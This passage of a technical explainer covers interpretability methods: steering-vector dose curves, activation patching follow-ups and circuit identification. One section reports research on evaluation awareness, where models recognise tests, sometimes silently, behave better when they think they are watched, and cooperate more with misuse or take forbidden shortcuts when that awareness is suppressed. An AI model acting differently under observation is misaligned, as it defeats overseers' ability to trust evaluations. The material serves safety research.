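|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 20% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Vector B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 40% | 91% | 99% |

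Potency describes the dose a vector needs, so a lower m means a more potent vector. Efficacy is the largest effect the vector can achieve. Vector A is more potent and vector B has the higher efficacy, but an experiment at dose 5 alone can't distinguish them. Raising the dose of vector B can produce the missing 60%, but raising the dose of vector A can't, so with A the rest has to come from another direction or another part of the model.

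The 40% does not measure how much of the behaviour normally depends on the steered location in either case, because the researcher chose the size of the change. The model might never produce a change that large on its own, or it might routinely produce a larger one.

### Why curves flatten or turn back

Some plateaus come from the score, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Others come from normalisation, which keeps the state each layer receives at roughly the same length. For example, a state might have length 10 and the steering vector might have length 1 and be at right angles to it. After steering at dose d and rescaling to length 1, the state has a component of d/√(100 + d²) along the steering vector and 10/√(100 + d²) along its original direction.

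| Dose | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the steering vector | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Along the original state | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Going from dose 20 to dose 40 adds little to the first row but nearly halves the second, which contains the information about the prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, at very large doses, normalisation drives the logits towards a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. A plateau at high doses may therefore mean only that the vector is so large that little else affects the logits.

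A curve can also be flat at low doses. If a state lies in a stable region of activation space, where small changes barely affect the output, the behaviour changes only once the dose is large enough to push the state out of that region. Someone who tested vector B only up to dose 2 would have concluded that it had little or no effect.

As steering strength increases, many effects rise and then fall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to personality traits and imitations of public figures. They used doses from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Expression of the trait typically peaked at a low or moderate dose and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range. For most personas, the overall slope of the trait score against dose was negative. Someone looking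 only at the slope would conclude that the vectors suppress the trait, although they increased it at low doses.

A model that produces gibberish isn't expressing any personality, so the decline at high strengths is weak evidence about the vector's direction. Efficacy is more useful when defined as the largest effect at strengths where the output is still coherent. Even then, it partly depends on how well the researcher estimated the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as strength increased.

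Curved representations may add to the problem. If natural states lie on a circle of radius r, a straight push of length d along the tangent ends up √(r² + d²) − r away from the circle. That distance is 0.02r for a push of 0.2r, but 0.41r for a push of r. The same steering vector can therefore keep the state close to natural ones at low strength and move it far from them at higher strength. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, steered along fitted curves instead of straight lines, which worked better for many traits in two small models. On synthetic data with controlled curvature, the advantage grew as curvature increased. These results make curvature a plausible cause of some reversals in language models, but they don't establish it, since a more flexible method could work better for other reasons.

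### Samples that move the wrong way

A dose–response curve is an average over inputs, so it can hide differences between them. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, once for the answer that shows the behaviour and once for the answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. They scored steering by the logit difference between the two answers.

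Steering had a positive effect on average, but it moved the score in the opposite direction on about a third of the samples. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset. At 50%, the average effect can be positive only if the gains are larger than the losses. Tan, Chanin and colleagues had reported the same pattern in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the source of the measure that Braun and colleagues used. According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues also found that many behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength they tried.

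A stronger dose can raise the average effect while making some samples worse. Suppose two thirds of samples gain 2 points per unit of dose and the remaining third lose 1. Going from dose 1 to dose 3 raises the average effect from +1 to +3, but the effect on the losing third goes from −1 to −3. Most of Braun and colleagues' experiments used a dose of 1, however, so the one-third figure was measured at a single dose, and some of those samples might respond differently at another.

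Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would steer well.

The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences averaged to produce it. If two samples have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because averaging cancels the larger component of each difference and leaves only the small component they share.

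The second measure is d′, the distance along the steering direction between the group of states with the behaviour and the group without it, divided by the groups' spread. A high d′ means that the two groups hardly overlap. Datasets that scored high on either measure had larger average effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

Braun and colleagues also built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. Since nearly perpendicular vectors can steer about equally well, a good steering effect is poor evidence that a vector matches the direction the model itself uses.

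*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, concludes that a single added vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The two measures fit that explanation, but they would also fit datasets whose questions don't test one consistent behaviour. The differences would then scatter regardless of the model's geometry.

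Bas and Novak found no relationship between a vector's separation and its success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). This is a good reason not to choose vectors by raw separation, but it is much weaker evidence about d′, so it conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to. They measured separation as the raw difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread. Two groups 10 units apart overlap heavily if their standard deviation is 10, while two groups 2 units apart are cleanly separated if their standard deviation is 0.2. Bas and Novak also measured success by the trait score after steering rather than the change steering caused, so a trait the model shows anyway would count as a success.

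### One ratio cannot separate potency from efficacy

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing on single chat prompts, but many models now run as agents, which call tools over many turns. Researchers can describe how steering carries over by dividing its effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat at the same strength. A ratio above 1 seems to mean that the agent setting amplifies the vector's effect.

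Pinto measured whole dose-response curves in both settings and found that the ratio changes with the dose. In one experiment that steered Qwen2.5-7B towards a behaviour, the ratio fell from 10.05 to 0.835 as the dose rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. Either model could therefore look like an amplifier or an attenuator, depending on the dose.

The formula for vectors A and B shows how this can happen. At very low doses, the effect is approximately E × (d/m)ⁿ, so

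ratio at low doses ≈ (E_agent / E_chat) × (m_chat / m_agent)ⁿ

ratio at high doses ≈ E_agent / E_chat

The first ratio depends on potency, efficacy and steepness, while the second depends only on efficacy. Pinto proposes comparing the midpoints instead, the doses that produce half the maximum effect in each setting.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
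| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

The units of dose differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across them. In the agent setting, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma need a little over 60% of their chat dose, and Llama needs about a fifth more than its chat dose. The small difference in Qwen2.5-3B could be due to chance.

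With Qwen2.5-7B's midpoints, equal plateaus and a steepness of 5, the formula gives a ratio of about 10 at low doses and 1 at high doses. A moderate change in potency can thus look like a tenfold amplification. (The steepness is chosen for illustration, and the formula doesn't explain why the measured ratio ended below 1. Pinto's own tests also reject the idea that the curves differ only by a shift.)

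A ratio near 1 can be just as misleading, because potency may still have changed. Potency had moved in opposite directions in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, yet the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53. At these doses, both curves were too close to their plateaus for the changes in potency to show up in the ratio.

Midpoints also fail if the response rises and then falls again at higher doses. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response reached 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to −0.005 at dose 43, after its output had become incoherent. The fitted midpoint was 37.1, where the response was falling, compared with 16.7 in chat, which suggested that the agent setting needed more than twice the dose. But the measured response crossed one half at a dose 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case, which would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

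To catch such cases, Pinto also steered with at least five random vectors of the same length as the real one, and distrusted any midpoint above the strength at which the real vector's effect was no longer clearly different from theirs. A method for predicting the shift failed on new data, so for now researchers have to measure the curve in the setting where they intend to use the vector.

### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

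These questions matter when developers use steering to judge whether a model is safe. Language models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes an attempt to measure this effect by steering against the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

The researchers built four vectors from pairs of prompts. One contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation, another contrasted fiction with reality, and two contrasted system prompts describing evaluation with ones describing ordinary use. They subtracted each vector at every layer at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of the model's state in its middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept degenerate output negligible.

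Automated audits use another AI model to probe Claude for misbehaviour. In these audits, inhibiting the testing-versus-conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made Claude mention less often that it might be in a test. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts rose most, while deception of users and power-seeking rose less. With this vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors had substantially smaller effects.

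On other tests, the intervention had almost no effect. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users all stayed near zero. Scores on a biology benchmark didn't change either, so that test gave no evidence that the model had been hiding its ability.

The audit result supports the claim that, at this strength, this vector makes Opus 4.6 more willing to go along with certain harmful requests. It doesn't measure how much of the model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, because the intervention removed only some of that belief. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that translates internal states into words, to look for test awareness that Claude didn't express. Steering almost eliminated expressed awareness and substantially reduced unexpressed awareness, though unexpressed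 awareness remained fairly common.

(The remaining rate is hard to interpret, because Anthropic counted a transcript as aware if the oracle mentioned a test at any of 50 sampled tokens. With a false alarm rate of 2% per token, and independent errors, 64% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. The drop under steering is more informative than the level.)

Suppose that inhibition removes half of a model's awareness that it is being tested and raises misbehaviour by 1 point. Removing the other half might add nothing, another point or much more, depending on the shape of the curve relating misbehaviour to awareness. A measurement at one strength doesn't show that shape, and Anthropic couldn't go much higher without damaging the output. The near-zero results also don't show that the model's refusal to blackmail is independent of its suspicion, because a model that still suspects a test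 may still behave as it would in one.

The true effect of evaluation awareness could be smaller than the measured increase, as well as larger. Anthropic points out that asking "is this a test?" may also be part of how the model recognises misuse in real conversations. If so, the vector would have weakened a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

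### What random controls add

Steering might make any model behave worse just by disturbing it, so Anthropic also steered with several control vectors. These vectors, which Anthropic calls random, come from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They are arguably a stricter control than random directions because they shift the model's state along differences that real text produces. They had much smaller effects on the audits, which makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the audit result.

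The controls can't show that the effect comes specifically from evaluation awareness. A vector that contrasts testing with conversation may also encode how formal, suspicious or artificial a situation is, and the control sentences about trains don't test for that.

The number of controls also limits the conclusion. If a vector of interest and five controls are all equally useless, the vector of interest will still have the largest effect one time in six. With four vectors of interest and the same five controls, the chance that one of the four has the largest effect is four in nine. The size of the gap is therefore stronger evidence than the ranking. Confidence intervals computed over audit transcripts don't solve this problem, since they account for the choice of conversations but not the choice of vectors.

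### The same test on later models

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic repeated the inhibition test on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, reports that cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts rose again, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

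*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a review by Mythos Preview that was included in the card. The review lists as a concern that inhibiting evaluation awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in other recent models. Pinto's argument applies here. If each model was steered at only one strength, the larger effect could mean that Opus 4.7's honesty depends more on evaluation awareness, or that the same strength suppresses more of that awareness in Opus 4.7.

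Other evidence on later models measures something else. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 translates internal states into words instead of inhibiting them. In some transcripts, the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it and behaved well, but in others it seemed to recognise that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. If awareness improves behaviour in some cases and worsens it in others, the average effect could look modest even if many individual effects are large.

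cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related criticism of the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema argues that the card offers little or no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction.

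Changing the prompt instead of steering avoids having to choose a steering strength. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a test of this kind and describes it as tentative. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures give the total effect of one sentence in one artificial environment. They don't give the total effect of evaluation awareness, because the model may have suspected a test even without the sentence.

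### A model whose deployed behaviour was known

Nobody knows how Claude would behave on the audits if it were certain that they were real, so the denominator of the fraction is unknown. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. They first trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints (Python labels that specify what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always signals a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings.

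After training, the model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made it behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues had built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't simply reflect the trained behavior.

The researchers could observe the model's behavior in both evaluation and deployment, so they could calculate how much of the difference a given dose removed. Suppose the model used type hints in 80% of evaluation runs and 20% of deployment runs. A dose that lowered the evaluation rate to 35% would have removed 45 of the 60 percentage points, or 75% of the difference. A stronger dose that lowered it to 5% would have overshot the deployment rate, but it would look better to someone who didn't know that rate.

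This shows that steering can recover deployed behaviour in at least one case, but a vector that works on one planted habit may not work in another model. Anthropic built two of its four vectors from Hua and colleagues' system prompts, and neither produced the main effect in Opus 4.6.

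## Follow-up experiments that tell the explanations apart

Any of the causes described so far can produce a 40% effect, so the size of an effect isn't enough to identify its cause. A second experiment can tell the causes apart if they would lead to different results.

### What each cause predicts

The predictions below assume that patching a few directions of an internal state recovers 40% of the total effect, except in the last row, which assumes a steering vector with a 40% effect. Each row also assumes that only one cause is at work. Rescoring means measuring the effect by the logit difference instead of by probability or answer flips. Joint patching also patches other components that the researcher suspects. Freezing holds later components at their outputs from before the patch, and clamping keeps later neurons within the ranges they take on natural prompts.

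| Cause | Rescore in logits | Plot each input | Noising against denoising | Joint patching | Freeze later components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or baseline | Fraction changes, here or with a new replacement value | Extremes where the total effect is small | Equal in logits | Adds up in logits only | Same or smaller |
| Open route | Still partial | One peak | Equal | Adds up to 100% | Same or smaller |
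| Backup | Still partial | One wide peak | Denoising larger | More than the sum | Noising effect grows |
| Counterweight | Still partial | One peak | Equal | More than the sum; removing the partner alone raises the score | Effect grows |
| Interaction | Still partial | Varies with the partner's state | Unequal | More or less than the sum | Falls if the parts combine there |
| Wrong subspace | Still partial | One peak | Equal | Short of 100% | Excess from attention disappears |
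| Unnatural state | Still partial | Irregular | Often unequal | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Mixed inputs | About the same on every scale | Two peaks | Equal | Other components supply the remaining inputs | Same or smaller |
| Steering dose | Still partial | One peak | Equal at matched doses | Adds up until the curve flattens | Same or smaller |

| Cause | Sweep the dose | Widen the subspace | Patch the whole state | Clamp later activity |
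|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or baseline | Straight in logits, curved in probability | No gain | Same distortion | No change |
| Open route | Straight | No gain | Also 40% | No change |
| Backup | Bends if the backup switches on, straight if it responds gradually | No gain | Also 40% | Little change |
| Counterweight | Straight | No gain | Also 40% | No change |
| Interaction | Often curved | No gain | Also 40% | No change |
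| Wrong subspace | Straight | Fraction rises | Larger, or smaller if the subspace holds too much | No change |
| Unnatural state | Normal at first, then erratic | Rises or falls | Differs | Effect changes |
| Mixed inputs | Some inputs never move | No gain | Also two peaks | No change |
| Steering dose | A different dose closes the gap | No gain | Larger | Changes only if the dose is too strong |

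Backups and counterweights both make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, and in both cases the effect grows when later components are frozen. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to remove the later component alone.

These are ideal cases. In GPT-2 small, for example, the table predicts equal fractions for noising and denoising the Name Mover Heads, but the measured fractions differ, probably in part because of the counterweight head 10.7.

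### Cheap checks first

The original experiment ran a clean, a corrupted and a patched forward pass for each prompt pair. If the researcher saved the outputs and activations, the follow-ups need the compute listed below.

| Follow-up | New forward passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Rescore; plot each input | 0 |
| Patch in the other direction | 1 |
| Patch the whole state | 1 |
| Freeze later components | 1 |
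| Clamp later neurons | 1, plus one for each natural prompt used to set the ranges |
| Sweep the dose | 1 per dose |
| Widen the subspace | 1 per width, plus training if the subspace is learned |
| Patch k components jointly | about k²/2 for all pairs, 2ᵏ for all subsets |

Rescoring comes first because it can change the number that the other tests are meant to explain. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with a forward pass. The plot comes next because, if it shows two peaks, the researcher should run the remaining tests separately on each group of inputs.

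The next step is to patch in the other direction. A clear difference between the fractions from the two directions suggests backups, interactions or unnatural states, while equal fractions suggest the other causes. Some results make later tests unnecessary. For example, if patching the whole state also gives 40%, widening the subspace is unlikely to help.

Joint patching comes last because the number of runs it needs grows fastest as components are added. Twelve components have 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs. The earlier tests leave fewer components to patch jointly.

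The number of prompt pairs matters too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a circuit. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from another prompt, and counted the intervention as a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

To test whether some small set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, researchers often try many sets on the same prompts and report the best success rate. That rate tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

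He et al. instead keep drawing new prompt pairs until the evidence is strong enough to limit false claims to 5%. In seven language models, this method confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads is enough, using 32 to 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more interventions: about 1,000 to rule out each head in a model on its own, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair.

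Removing components one at a time can miss a group that can be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three components whose values are x₂, x₁ and x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output equals x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it working.

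### One case from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has 200 prompt pairs with a clean score of +4 and a corrupted score of −4. Noising head A lowers the score from +4 to +0.8, a drop of 3.2 points, or 40% of the 8-point gap between the clean and corrupted scores. She runs five follow-up experiments.

1. **Separate logits.** The right answer's logit fell by 1.6 and the wrong answer's rose by 1.6. The patch moved the model towards the other answer, so it didn't just damage the model's knowledge of both.
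2. **A plot of each input.** The fractions have one peak at 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This rules out a mixture of full effects and no effects.
3. **Denoising.** Restoring head A in the corrupted run raises the score from −4 to +0.8, or 60%. The larger fraction under denoising suggests a backup, though another interaction or an unnatural state could also explain it.
4. **Freezing.** She noises head A again but holds all later components at their clean outputs. The score now falls to −0.8, an effect of 60%. Later components had therefore restored 1.6 points. The saved activations show that only one of them, head C, had changed its direct effect.
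5. **Joint patching.** Head B, in the same layer as A, attends to the same name. She noises every combination of the three heads.

| Heads noised | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +4 | −4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −4 |
| Effect | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Noising head C alone changes nothing, so C is not a counterweight. With C noised, the effects of A and B are 60% and 40%, which add up to their joint effect of 100%. Therefore, of the 60% missing from the first result, head B carries 40% as an open route and head C restores 20% as a backup.

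The follow-ups took eight new passes per pair, or 1,600 in all. From single-head patches alone, she would have concluded that A and B matter equally and that another 20% was missing.

The first result showed that, on these prompts, noising head A moves the score 40% of the way to its corrupted value when the rest of the model can change in response.

The full set of experiments supports a stronger claim: "On these prompts, with head C held at its normal output, head A accounts for 60% of the total effect and head B for 40%. When only A is noised, C compensates for a third of A's contribution."

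### All subsets of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve MLP neurons in real language models for each question and measured the effect of each of their 4,096 subsets at the last word of the prompt.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting the twelve neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The twelve neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing them together, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on new questions.

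But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question, so zeroing them removes a constant signal that the answer depends on, not information about a particular capital. Testing the 4,096 subsets did not show this, but one run with a different replacement value would have.

The second study used questions with an intermediate step. For example, a model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz patched in neuron values from a question that asks only for the main character. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching twelve random neurons never did.

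In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This looks like an OR structure, but only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs clearly interacted. A subset's effect was typically about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

Crossing a threshold can explain much of the pattern. If effects add up, two separate subsets can each change the answer only if the whole group pushes the score more than twice as far as necessary, which is easier when the model starts with a small lead. Such subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data.)

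Part of the effect also came from disruption alone, since patching in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the lead. Values from the matching question reduced the score by 152% to 189% of the lead, enough to reverse the preference.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and additive gates

Testing every combination is impossible for a whole model, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by combining two searches, one for connections that matter under noising and one for those that matter under denoising.

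- Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Connections found by both belong to additive gates.

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The table gives the component's remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

| Connections kept | AND | OR | Additive |
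|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selection guarantees part of this pattern, because a connection is labeled OR only if noising it alone does little. The stronger evidence is that removing both OR connections eliminates the effect, while removing a second AND connection after the first causes almost no further loss.

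Combining the searches also finds more of the mechanism the model uses. Chen and colleagues removed circuits of 200 connections and measured the model's remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of the mechanism.

| Search method | Noising only | Noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections one by one | 65% | 60% |
| Estimating effects from gradients | 68% | 46% |
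| Learning which connections to keep | 59% | 56% |

The gradient method improves most because under noising it misses OR gates entirely, just as it would miss a dormant backup. Adding the second search at most doubles the computation, and the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from noising alone, or better.

The gates also fit the known circuit. AND gates mostly join components with different functions, for example when an Induction Head needs input from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. OR gates mostly join components with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head.

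However, the labels depend on the cut-offs. A connection with head A's fractions (40% under noising and 60% under denoising) would be labelled OR with a cut-off of 50% and additive with a cut-off of 30%, although it is partly additive and partly backed up. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, additive connections are also labelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by keeping about equal numbers from both searches. They acknowledge that the three labels don't describe other structures, such as XOR.

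### Can experiments single out one explanation?

Even a complete set of tests may leave several explanations that fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

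In one study, researchers first searched a network for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, 536 ways of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons fitted the neurons' activity, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They then reversed the order, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that implement them. They found 159 different placements with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score did not identify the algorithm or its location.

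The number of explanations rose with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The last layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Simple tasks probably account for some of this. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few inputs on which an explanation could fail. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also accepted a circuit if it reproduced the answers in isolation. They didn't test what the rest of the network could do without it, and that test would probably eliminate some candidates. They argue that anyone who expects the problem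 to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for the indirect object task that both have perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. Makou and colleagues found that even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits that worked about equally well. They attribute this to interchangeable connections, since small differences in the data can change which of them a search selects. They suggest keeping the connections that most runs select.

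When a circuit is defined by selected connections, a test of it also has to keep only those connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a good score could come largely from connections that the search had rejected.

Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But two explanations that agree on every experiment so far can disagree on the next one. In the invented case, a direct interaction between A and B and a backup at C were both still possible after the third follow-up. They predict different results for noising A and C together, which matters to someone who wants to switch the behaviour off.

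### Models whose circuit is known

Researchers can check inferred circuits directly if they build the model themselves. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect object task with a specified circuit, then tested how well different methods ranked its connections. The score is the ranking probability used in the search for backup heads, so guessing should give about 0.5. The last column shows how far the circuits' faithfulness in GPT-2 small is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

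| Method | Score in the known model | Faithfulness gap in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The best method ranks a true connection above a false one about four times in five, so its circuits still contain errors. Exact patching measures each effect directly instead of estimating it, but it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples because exact patching is slow, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, so a score of 0.28 suggests a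 more systematic error.

Exact patching also had the best faithfulness in GPT-2 small, while the mean-replacement version was good at finding the true connections in the known model but had poor faithfulness in GPT-2 small. A method's faithfulness in one model is therefore a poor guide to whether it finds the true connections in another. Because the two columns come from different models, they can't show that faithfulness is misleading within either one.

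This comparison uses one task and one model with a known circuit. A model trained to follow a single specified circuit probably has fewer backup components, and fewer components that counteract others, than an ordinary language model. The methods may therefore make more errors in models where such components are common.
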